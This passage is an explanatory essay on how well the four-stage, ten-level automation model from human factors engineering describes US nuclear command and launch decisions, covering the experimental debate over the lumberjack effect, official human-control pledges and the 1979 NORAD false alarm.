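# Limits of the four-stage automation model for distributed nuclear command

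## What is the four-stage model, and how does it map onto a nuclear launch decision?

The four-stage model classifies automation by which part of a person's task a machine takes over. It comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided such tasks into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. They intended the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far.

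Discussions of AI and nuclear weapons often rely on the same division without naming it. Officials who promise to keep a "human in the loop" commonly mean that machines may detect missiles and sort data while a person decides whether to launch. But the 2000 model describes one operator doing one task, such as an air traffic controller keeping aircraft apart. A nuclear launch decision involves a large organisation working across many sites, and some of the work happens years before any crisis. Whether the model describes such a decision well depends on what its stages contain and which parts of the organisation correspond to them.

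### The four stages

Parasuraman and colleagues started from a simplified four-step model of how people handle information, in which a person senses something, perceives it and holds it in working memory, decides what to do about it, and responds. A machine can perform a counterpart of each step. They defined automation as any device that does, wholly or partly, something a person used to do or could conceivably do.

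*Information acquisition* is the sensing and registering of data. At a low level of automation, a machine might only point a radar at the part of the sky the operator needs to watch. At a middle level, it sorts the incoming data or highlights some of it. At a high level, it filters the data, and the operator sees only what passes the filter. The step from highlighting to filtering matters a good deal because the operator can no longer check the data that the machine did not select.

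*Information analysis* is inference from those data. A basic form is extrapolation, such as a display that shows where an aircraft will be in two minutes if it holds its course. A more advanced form is integration, in which the machine combines several variables into a single value or picture.

*Decision selection* is the choice among possible actions. Parasuraman and colleagues separated it from analysis, arguing that a machine cannot recommend an action without some assumption, open or hidden, about how good or bad the outcomes would be. For example, predicting that two aircraft will pass within a mile of each other is analysis, but recommending that one of them climb also requires weighing a collision against a detour.

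*Action implementation* means carrying out the choice. Automation at this stage replaces the operator's hand or voice. The original paper's example is a photocopier, which can leave the sorting and stapling to the user or do some or all of it automatically.

Any system has a level of automation at each stage, and the four levels can differ. A hospital monitor may acquire and analyse information with almost no human help but neither recommend nor take any action. An industrial robot may have a very high level of automation in action implementation and a low level at the other three stages. Rating each stage separately was the model's main advance on earlier schemes, which gave a system a single level.

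### The ten levels

The best known of those earlier schemes was a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Parasuraman and colleagues took it over. In slightly shortened form, it runs as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person takes every decision and action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
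3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so.
10. It selects and acts with no regard to the person.

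The scale mostly concerns decision selection and what follows from it. Parasuraman and colleagues held that the other stages also have levels between fully manual and fully automatic, though not necessarily these ten.

For weapons, the important boundary lies between levels 5 and 6. A person can stop the machine at both levels, but if the person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a broken telephone line, the machine acts only at level 6. The phrase "human oversight" fits both levels equally well, which is a reason to prefer the scale. But the scale has only one dimension, and it is easy to read it as implying that every gain in automation removes an equal amount of human control. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions of the levels more seriously than expected.

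### From description to design

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a procedure for using the model. The designer identifies which of the four stages a function belongs to, picks a provisional level of automation, and then examines how that level would affect the person who works with the machine. This step comes before assessing the machine's quality because, as they put it, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They named four effects on human performance to look for.

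Automation can lower mental workload, but a system that is awkward to start or needs a lot of data entry can raise it, sometimes at the busiest moment. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, tends to suffer when somebody or something else makes the decisions. Complacency is the failure to check a machine that is nearly always right, so that its rare failures pass unnoticed. It is close to what later writers call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People also get worse at tasks they no longer practise. The last three effects compound each other. A person who has stopped checking, has lost track of the situation and is out of practice is badly placed to take over when the automation fails, and taking over is usually the reason for having a person there.

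If the provisional level survives this examination, the designer tests it against secondary criteria. The chief ones are the reliability of the automation and the cost of a wrong decision or action. Parasuraman and colleagues treated risk in the usual engineering way, as the probability of an error multiplied by its cost:

risk = P(error) × cost of error

The designer then revises the level and repeats the procedure. This yields a range of acceptable levels for each stage rather than a single correct answer.

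The paper's advice for high-risk work follows from these criteria. Designers can heavily automate information acquisition and information analysis if the automation is reliable and its effects on the operator are acceptable. They can also heavily automate decision selection where errors do little harm. Where errors would do great harm and a person must be ready to step in, they should keep automation of decision selection low, with the machine offering or suggesting options and the person choosing among them. The advice to automate the early stages more than the choice itself is the part of the paper most relevant to nuclear command. It is also an empirical claim about how people behave with different kinds of help, which experimenters have since tested.

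Parasuraman and colleagues made a narrow exception for cases where the operator has no time to respond, accepting a high level of decision automation even at high risk. In a fighter aircraft, for example, a system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground may have to act when the pilot has lost consciousness. This exception matters to anybody who wants to apply the model to a decision with a deadline of minutes.

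The model's inventors called the division into four stages a gross simplification of human information processing. They noted that in most real tasks the stages depend on one another and overlap in time, and that perception and action can also be seen as a repeating cycle instead of a line from stimulus to response. They defended the model as useful in practice and did not claim to have settled how the mind works. Some later criticism of the model repeats what they had already conceded. A fair critic has to show that the simplification causes problems in a particular use.

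### How the United States commands its nuclear weapons

In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, defines nuclear command and control (NC2) as the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations through established command lines. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, facilities, equipment and communication links that make this possible. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, describes NC2 as the ways and NC3 as the means.

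The Department of Defense lists five functions:

- *Situation monitoring* is the collection and assessment of information about friendly and hostile forces and about events in the world.
- *Planning* is the writing and revising of plans for using nuclear weapons.
- *Decision-making* covers the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
- *Force direction* is the implementation of what they decide, including orders to stop or to disable weapons.
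- *Force management* is the assigning, training, deploying and maintaining of the forces.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the apparatus consists of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, which belong to several military services and commands. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces it to a line of Arctic radar stations from the 1950s and to SAGE, an air defence system that linked command centres through one of the first computer networks. Radars to detect missiles followed in later decades, then satellites, then mobile command posts, often under separate programmes, and nobody designed the apparatus as a whole. Information acquisition has thus been automated for about as long as nuclear warning has existed.

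A requirement that Cortino and Murphy describe as "always/never" governs the whole apparatus. The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the conditions, including after a nuclear attack on the command system. No weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. These two demands conflict, because an extra lock or a second confirmation makes an unauthorised launch less likely but also makes it slightly more likely that a genuine order fails to get through.

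This complicates the model's treatment of risk, because a designer has to multiply probability by severity for two errors, launching wrongly and failing to launch, and a change that lowers one risk may raise the other. There is no track record from which to estimate either probability with confidence, and the potential harm is far greater than in air traffic control. Designers can still use the formula to work out what to ask, but it will not give them a decisive number.

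### From the sensor to the crew

The best documented route to a launch decision begins with an attack on the United States. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of lift-off. Radars in places including Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then detect and track the missile during the middle part of its flight.

The reports go into a system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, which the Department of Defense describes in four steps. *Surveillance* is the detection, processing and reporting of events. *Correlation* combines data from different sensors and adds intelligence. In the *warning* step, staff check whether the information is valid, using automated displays and voice calls to the sensor sites. *Assessment* is a judgement of how likely it is that an attack is in progress. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and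 Canadian air defence command, makes that judgement for North America by combining the sensor data with his own view of their validity. The commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates the nuclear forces, validates the warnings for other regions.

The system looks for agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, typically an infrared satellite and a radar. A fault or an unusual natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause the same false reading in the other. This check protects against bad sensor data, but it protects less against an error introduced later, when a person or machine interprets both readings.

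The assessment then goes by emergency conference to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority describes the steps that follow. Military leaders explain the possible attack and the president's options. An aide who is always near the president carries the "football", a satchel that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of them or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM to prepare another. To order a launch, the president identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with personal codes, reportedly printed on a card he carries, and gives the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. Command centres send it as an emergency action message to missile silos, submarines and bombers, where crews carry it out. If the fixed centres no longer exist, command can pass to aircraft,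 one type of which can itself launch land-based missiles.

The advisers in the conference have no veto. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. Officers must obey a legal order from a competent authority. Doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

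A missile from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. If the president wants to launch before the attack damages the forces or the command system, detection, assessment, conference, choice and transmission must all happen within that time. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that the president would have under 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose.

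The model's exception for time-critical action covers cases where nobody can use the time available, so the case for applying it to a launch decision is weak. Ten minutes is very little time for such a choice, but it is far more than an unconscious pilot has. The deadline is also partly a policy choice. Submarines might survive an attack and bombers can take off early, so a president can wait and retaliate later. Some analysts want to remove the option to launch promptly because the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Its defenders reply that a president is free to delay, that a president and his advisers would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack by Russia or another country, and that having both options strengthens deterrence. Both sides assume that a person can still use the minutes available.

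### Work that precedes the crisis

The book in the satchel is the product of long preparation. Presidential guidance sets objectives. Commands nominate targets, and the Defense Intelligence Agency models how each would stand up to a nuclear explosion. Planners then match weapons to targets with a short calculation, which the Department of Defense sets out in its handbook. The probability of arrival (PA) is the product of the weapon system's reliability (WSR), its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch (PLS) and its chance of penetrating the defences (PTP). Multiplying this by the probability of damage (PD), which assumes that the weapon has arrived and detonated, gives the damage expectancy (DE):

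PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

DE = PD × PA

With invented values of 0.9 for reliability, 0.9 for survival, 0.95 for penetration and 0.9 for damage, PA is about 0.77 and DE about 0.69. Planners who need more certainty can assign a second weapon to the same target, perhaps from a different kind of launcher.

By the time a president opens the book, other people have already selected the targets, the acceptable degree of damage and the combinations of weapons. The president's options resemble level 3 on the ten-level scale, at which a computer narrows the options down to a few. But here planning staffs do the narrowing, with the help of computer models, long before the event. The scale describes how a choice is divided between a computer and its operator, so it has no obvious place for other people who shaped the choice beforehand.

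### Setting the path against the stages

No published study appears to apply the four-stage model by name to all of NC3, so the table is a reconstruction. It assigns each step in the official descriptions to the stage that fits it best.

| Stage | Step on the launch path | What machines do | What people do | NC2 function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Detecting and tracking missiles | Satellites and radars collect, process and report data | Crews run the sensor sites and answer voice checks | Situation monitoring |
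| Information analysis | Correlating reports and assessing whether an attack is in progress | Warning systems combine data and display events | Staff check validity, and the responsible commander judges the likelihood of attack | Situation monitoring, with some decision-making |
| Decision selection | Conference, review of options, president's choice | Communication systems connect the conference, and planning models have helped to shape the options | Planners prepare the options, advisers explain them, the president chooses | Planning and decision-making |
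| Action implementation | Identifying the president, sending the order, launching | Networks carry the message, and launch systems respond to the crews | Officers confirm who gave the order, and crews carry it out | Force direction |

The model fits a launch decision well in broad terms. In its brief on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service summarises NC3 as collecting information on threats, conveying it to the president, advising on responses, passing on the president's choice and controlling the forces, which is close to the model's sequence. The table also shows why the model appeals to policy writers. Machines already perform most of the tasks in the top row and people hold the decision, which is roughly the profile that Parasuraman and colleagues recommended for high-risk tasks.

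Some functions fit the model less well. Force management has no row in the table because training crews and maintaining missiles are not stages in handling a warning. Planning comes third in the table although it happens first. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* lists four functions, which also match the stages imperfectly. Detecting and characterising an attack covers acquisition and part of analysis. The presidential conference both assesses the attack and determines a response, so it combines analysis and decision. Communicating the decision is action implementation. The remaining function, lasting control over the forces that survive, comes after the four stages.

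Cortino and Murphy add that the five official functions are distinct on paper but will blur together in a crisis, as leaders and operators rush to reconcile conflicting reports. This is their judgement, and they cite no case to support it. Parasuraman and colleagues similarly conceded that the stages overlap in the mind of one operator. In the table, though, the "operator" is an entire organisation, so a blurred boundary may lie between two commands.

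### Where official promises put the human

Governments' promises about human control of nuclear weapons cover different stages of the model. The widest comes from France, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P3). In a 2022 working paper for the United NATIONS, which Shanahan quotes, they promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. *Executing* corresponds to action implementation. *Informing* covers information acquisition and analysis, so the promise extends well beyond the president's choice. The working paper does not mention AI.

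The US Nuclear Posture Review of the same year, an executive statement of nuclear policy, uses nearly the same wording. As the Congressional Research Service quotes it, the United States will keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Satellites already detect launches automatically, so neither text can mean that people must do all the informing themselves. One workable interpretation is that somebody must check or judge what the machines report before it reaches the president, as the NORAD commander does. Both texts name the stages but don't specify the level of automation at each.

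Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 contains a statement of policy on AI, under which the technology should not weaken nuclear safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service, the statement lists three areas where this could happen: the functioning of the weapons, "the validation of communication from command authorities", and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision requires "positive human actions". All three lie at or near action implementation. The general wording on safeguards might also cover warning and assessment, but Congress did not list them. It also wrote "should", which is weaker than a prohibition.

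In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a non-binding understanding that also covers the end of the path. According to Shanahan, they agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch. He welcomes the understanding but argues that it draws attention away from a harder problem, the effect of AI on the information leaders receive before they decide. Even the wider promise has been hard to spread. Shanahan notes that an early draft of the US State Department's declaration on responsible military AI included the "informing and executing" language, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

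The military position leaves room for considerable automation. General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, said that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, which Shanahan cites, unless "directly" is read very strictly. Shanahan worries more about intelligence tools and language models in ordinary military use, outside those systems and procedures. They could influence an assessment, and the people who rely on it might not know. He wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

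The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The ten-level scale shows how much such agreements would have to specify. Suppose one president receives a full set of options and an hour to discuss them, while another receives a single machine-generated recommendation and two minutes to approve it. A human authorises the launch in both cases, but the first arrangement is at level 2 and the second is at level 5.

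## How well does the model predict what people do with automation?

Under the four-stage model, designers of high-risk systems should automate analysis more heavily than the choice of action. This recommendation depends on the prediction that more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails, and that the harm grows once the machine helps them choose an action as well as understand the situation. The model can guide the design of nuclear command if this prediction holds for missile warning crews. If it holds only for students in a laboratory, designers can still use the model to sort functions into stages, but they have little reason to limit automation at one stage rather than another.

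### The lumberjack effect

Researchers call the trade-off between better performance in routine work and worse performance after a failure the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that helps surgeons navigate inside a patient. While it works, surgeons with a more automated version should be faster and more accurate, with a lower workload. If it fails or makes a mistake, they should do worse than surgeons who had less help. The proposed reason is that they have lost situation awareness.

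Several of the same researchers tested the effect in a 2014 meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results. They found 18 experiments from 1990 onwards that compared at least two amounts of automation. To rank such different systems, they combined the model's stages and levels into a single "degree of automation". The degree is higher when a system works at a higher level within a stage or helps at a later stage.

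Few of the experiments reported the effect sizes that a meta-analysis normally pools, so the team worked with rankings. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by result. They treated two results as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. A tau of 1 means the result rises with every step up in automation, −1 means it falls with every step, and 0 means no consistent direction.

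| Measure | Experiments with data | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The benefit in routine work is clear. The workload result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the situation awareness result narrowly passes it. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

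The meta-analysis also examined where the harm begins. Six of the experiments compared automation that supports analysis with automation that supports the choice of action. In these, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, far worse than the −0.34 for all the experiments with data. The team concluded that the critical boundary lies between analysis and decision selection. They reasoned that choosing an action helps a person keep the situation in mind, so someone who no longer chooses is less ready to take over.

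This is the best experimental support for letting machines analyse while people decide, but it is limited. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. The team also found the boundary only by searching the data afterwards. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis that needs a larger test.

### Students and professionals

The sharpest criticism of this evidence came from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear power plants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They accepted that the model might predict behaviour in simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but objected that the meta-analysis included no warning against applying its results to complex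 professional work.

They took the four experiments with non-students and added their own experiment with licensed reactor operators. The table below gives their tau values but omits secondary tasks, for which every entry was zero. A dash means there was no measurement.

| Participants and setting | Routine performance | Performance after breakdown | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
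| Military personnel routing drones, a task outside their expertise | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel supervising several drones in a futuristic scenario | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers in a medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots in a full-scope simulator | +1 | – | – | – |
| Licensed reactor operators in a full-scope simulator | 0 | – | 0 | +1 |

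Jamieson and Skraaning rightly saw little support in the table for the lumberjack effect. Only the airline pilots show the expected benefit in routine work, and no group shows the expected loss of situation awareness. But the table is also weak evidence against the effect. The most important prediction for safety is about performance after a breakdown, and only the air traffic control study has an entry for it.

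Under the ranking rule, a zero can mean either that automation made no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The study of several drones had three people in each condition. Performance tended to be worse under high automation (p = 0.07), but the result counts as zero because it missed the threshold. The air traffic study had 20 controllers, who did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than without one, though again the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14).

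### The reactor experiments

Reactor operators are the closest of these groups to a nuclear warning crew because they are trained professionals who follow procedures and rarely face the emergency they prepare for. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the full experiment. Eight licensed crews worked through procedures using a computerised system with one manual version and three increasingly automated ones. As they worked, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system would fail to close.

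More automation had no detectable effect on the crews' workload or how well they handled the fault. Their situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the model predicted. However, slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, show that crews with more automation reported more trouble staying in the loop and poorer cooperation with the machine.

Those slides give an effect size for each result, called partial eta squared. It runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much of the variation goes with the experimental condition once other known sources of variation are set aside. It follows from the test statistic F and its two degrees of freedom:

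partial η² = (df₁ × F) / (df₁ × F + df₂)

For out-of-the-loop difficulties, F(3, 63) = 5.12 gives a partial eta squared of 0.20, and for cooperation, F(3, 63) = 14.69 gives 0.41. Both match the slides. For situation awareness, F(3, 63) = 2.68 gives 0.11, but the slides print 0.30. The 0.30 seems to come from a narrower test of whether awareness rose steadily across the four versions, which Jamieson and Skraaning mention elsewhere. On the overall test, the improvement in awareness was borderline (p = 0.05) and smaller than the effect on operators' sense of being out of the loop.

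Wickens and colleagues argued that the experiment was not a proper test. One of their objections is that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, whereas here the valve failed and the procedure system kept working. A good aid might well help a crew manage a fault in the plant. This objection weakens the study as a test of the original hypothesis, but the situation it tested is realistic. Automation often works as designed on bad data or faulty equipment, as a warning system would if it correctly processed a false radar reading.

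They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators to judge how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Likewise, a warning officer may know that radar confirmation is important without having noticed that it never arrived. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure in their slides, arguing that it detected differences between scenarios in another experiment. That suggests it measures something real, though perhaps not a crew's grasp of events as they happen.

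The experiment's eight crews may also be too few to reveal a difference in handling the fault. Wickens and colleagues quote Jamieson and Skraaning as saying that they did not measure routine performance, so the study could not compare routine work with failure. Yet the 2018 table lists a zero for routine performance. The zero probably belongs in the failure column, since the published abstract reports no effect there.

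Finally, Wickens and colleagues thought, with some justification, that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the crews' own ratings too easily. Experienced operators may notice that they are losing track of the situation before their performance suffers, especially if they can compensate with extra effort. But people can also misjudge how well they are doing, so the ratings are a warning sign and can't replace the missing evidence of a decline in performance.

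In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. Later critics added that every scenario involved a valve stuck open, so crews probably expected the fault after the first run, and that crews had no competing tasks. Both would make a lumberjack effect harder to find. Wickens and colleagues themselves concluded that whether the effect extends to complex work was still an open question, which seems the fairest reading of this experiment.

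The slides describe an earlier experiment on automated procedures in a French simulator. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on failure performance, workload or situation awareness. The participants were licensed operators according to a summary table, but mostly engineers according to another slide. They worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. For these reasons, the experiment counts only slightly against the lumberjack effect.

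In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. Jamieson and Skraaning expected some of them to fall out of the loop. They narrowed the records to 17 probable cases, had experts examine each one, and concluded that the expected decline had not occurred. The operators had never worked with such powerful automation, which should have made trouble more likely. Still, the experiment had several other purposes, and the search for out-of-the-loop cases was exploratory.

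A more recent experiment used student novices on a simulated reactor. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (2025) compares automation that acts once the operator approves with automation that acts by itself unless something unusual happens. This difference is close to the one between levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. Participants felt more time pressure with the more independent version, rating the pressure at 28 out of 100, compared with 19 for the other. Yet they also responded about a fifth faster on a second task, which suggests they had attention to spare. So even the prediction that automation lowers workload depends on how one measures workload. The study examined workload and trust but not recovery from a breakdown, so it cannot settle the main dispute.

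Research on cars is also unsettled. Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed about how partial automation affects drivers' workload and how often they look away from the road.

### Levels outside the laboratory

A prediction about levels of automation is useful only if people can say what level a system has. In a 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic reactor scenarios by level. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce that classification by counting how many automatic devices were active and for how long, and combining the counts in various ways. None of the resulting indexes matched the experts' classification, and Jamieson and Skraaning could justify almost any level for a scenario by choosing a different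 index. If levels are this hard to assign to six scenarios at one plant, a single rating for the roughly 250 systems of US nuclear command would mean very little.

Several airlines also abandoned rigid definitions of automation levels after trying them in training and in flight, according to a 2013 report by a US aviation working group that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately and in many combinations, which cannot be ranked on a single scale. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

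That finding counts most heavily against a single scale. The four-stage model already gives each stage its own level, and a designer could also rate each function separately. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a scheme with enough scales to fit every system would describe each case without predicting anything. They also report that a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger asked a 2014 workshop on automated drilling whether anybody found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. This is only one anecdote, but it agrees with the airlines' experience. The car industry, by contrast, has adopted a standard with six levels of driving automation. Its widespread use shows that the standard helps people communicate, but not that it predicts what drivers will do.

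David Kaber's 2018 paper started this round of the debate. As Jamieson and Skraaning describe his position, he accepted that experiments on levels of automation had given inconsistent results, but he thought that finer distinctions between levels would improve predictions. He also argued that the existing models were useful and that researchers should keep them until they had something better. This argument is reasonable, because designers have to divide work between people and machines even when the science is incomplete, and a rough list of likely side effects is better than none. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a poor predictor is not useful in a safety-critical system, and that the problem probably lies in the concepts rather than a lack of detail.

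Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defended the approach, arguing that researchers could address some of Kaber's concerns about using the trade-off model in design by simplifying some parts and elaborating others. Sheridan, another of the model's inventors, was more doubtful. EE World, an engineering magazine, quotes him as arguing that a science of dividing functions between people and machines may be unachievable. He expected the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

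These positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests, since nobody denies that automation can leave people unprepared. Wickens and colleagues note that aviation accident reports often list loss of situation awareness and related problems as possible causes. Such reports show that the problem occurs among professionals but not how often, because flights on which automation prevented an accident leave no report to compare. The dispute is about whether designers can predict how large the problem will be from a system's stages and levels. So far they can do so only roughly, and mostly for simple tasks.

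### Applying the evidence to nuclear command

No comparable performance data for nuclear warning crews are public, so any conclusion about these crews must be inferred from other work. The experiments justify treating the lumberjack effect as a serious possibility, but they do not support a numerical estimate or the assumption that professional training removes the danger.

The lack of an effect among the reactor crews offers little reassurance, because even very rare errors matter in nuclear command. For illustration, suppose more automation doubled a crew's chance of accepting a false warning, from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. In a trial with eight crews at each degree of automation, there would be a nearly four in five chance that no crew made the error, in which case the trial would find no difference.

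The strongest finding of the 2014 meta-analysis concerns a less worrying kind of failure than the one nuclear planners most need to understand. It describes how people performed when the automation stopped and they had to take over. In a warning centre, the crew would at least know that their display had gone dark. A display that keeps working and shows a convincing but false attack is harder to deal with, because nothing prompts the crew to take over. The meta-analysis counted failures to notice wrong advice under situation awareness, where the results were mixed.

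The case for automating analysis heavily and decisions lightly also has a gap. One president might receive an assessment produced entirely by machines and then choose freely, while another receives an assessment from human analysts and one option suggested by a machine. The model's advice favours the first arrangement, but that president's free choice may be worth very little if the machine's assessment is wrong. The two cannot be ranked by degree of automation, because the first has a higher level at an earlier stage and the second has a lower level at a later stage, and none of the 18 experiments made such a comparison.

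Military commands could test some of this in exercises by giving real warning crews different amounts of automation and occasionally showing them a plausible false attack. They could also ask the crews whether they feel out of the loop, since the reactor operators reported this even when their measured performance did not decline. These exercises would still cover only part of the problem, because a nuclear warning passes through several commands before it reaches the president, whereas the crews in the reactor experiment shared one control room.

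## What does the model miss when many people at many sites decide together?

A missile warning reaches the president through a series of nodes, which are sites, crews or offices that receive information, judge it and pass something on. The four-stage model can describe any one node, just as it can describe an air traffic controller. It describes the whole series badly because each node has its own stages, and one node's task begins where another's ends.

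### One report in two stages

Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, has published a timeline of a hypothetical Russian attack. About a minute after launch, satellite data reach warning teams at several sites, including NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon's command centre. By the fourth minute, the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the warning.

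For a NORAD team, this is a complete task with four stages. The team receives the data, works out what they mean, chooses one of three answers and sends it. Choosing the answer is decision selection, because the team has to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a late one. For the president, who has not yet begun to decide, the same answer is information from someone else and belongs to acquisition or analysis.

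Whether a machine may issue the confidence level therefore depends on whose task the designer considers. Suppose software replaced the team. From the president's position, this would automate more of the analysis, which Parasuraman and colleagues accept if the software is reliable, but from the team's position it would automate a high-risk decision, which the researchers advise leaving to people. A government could truthfully promise that AI only supports analysis while removing the human judgement that starts the alarm.

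A change in procedure can also give the same report a new role. In June 1980, after the false alarms described below, the Joint Chiefs of Staff changed the rules for Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. According to *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a talking paper for the Joint Staff, SAC would now raise its readiness only after NORAD reported medium or high confidence, or after SAC received data directly from certain sensors. NORAD's judgement could now trigger action by SAC in Nebraska, although the level of automation had not changed at either site.

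### The same levels with different links

Rating every node separately removes the ambiguity about whose decision is meant, but the ratings still leave out how the nodes are connected.

The rule that combines the decisions of separate command posts determines which error is more common, but it doesn't appear in any post's rating. For example, two posts might have identical ratings, with people making the decision at both. Each post independently believes one false warning in ten and rejects one genuine warning in ten. If bombers start their engines whenever either post believes a warning, they will react to 19% of false warnings and miss 1% of attacks. If both posts have to agree, the bombers will react to only 1% of false warnings but miss 19% of attacks.

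The American warning system of 1979 and 1980 is a good test of whether such links matter in practice, because officials investigated its failures and much of what they wrote is now public. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes four main command posts: NORAD in Colorado, SAC in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon and an alternate centre in Maryland. Satellites and the coastal radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data straight to all four. Other radars, including the northern ones for detecting land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and passed on the results.

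When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts held a conference. A *missile display conference* connected the duty officers. A *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people and could order steps to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* would include the president, but none had taken place. From January 1979 to June 1980, the posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, nearly seven a day, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference.

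### November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a test scenario appeared on NORAD's live warning display. NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Staff at NORAD could not immediately tell that it was false. The fullest official account is Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Jimmy Carter, in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

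Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning did not look like a local glitch because it appeared at more than one site. But the sites were showing the same NORAD data, so their agreement was no better evidence than a single screen.

The direct connection to the sensors helped. In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff began to see them at about the same time. Their display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, while normally working radars and satellites detected nothing. By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment, so the two figures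 may have different starting points.

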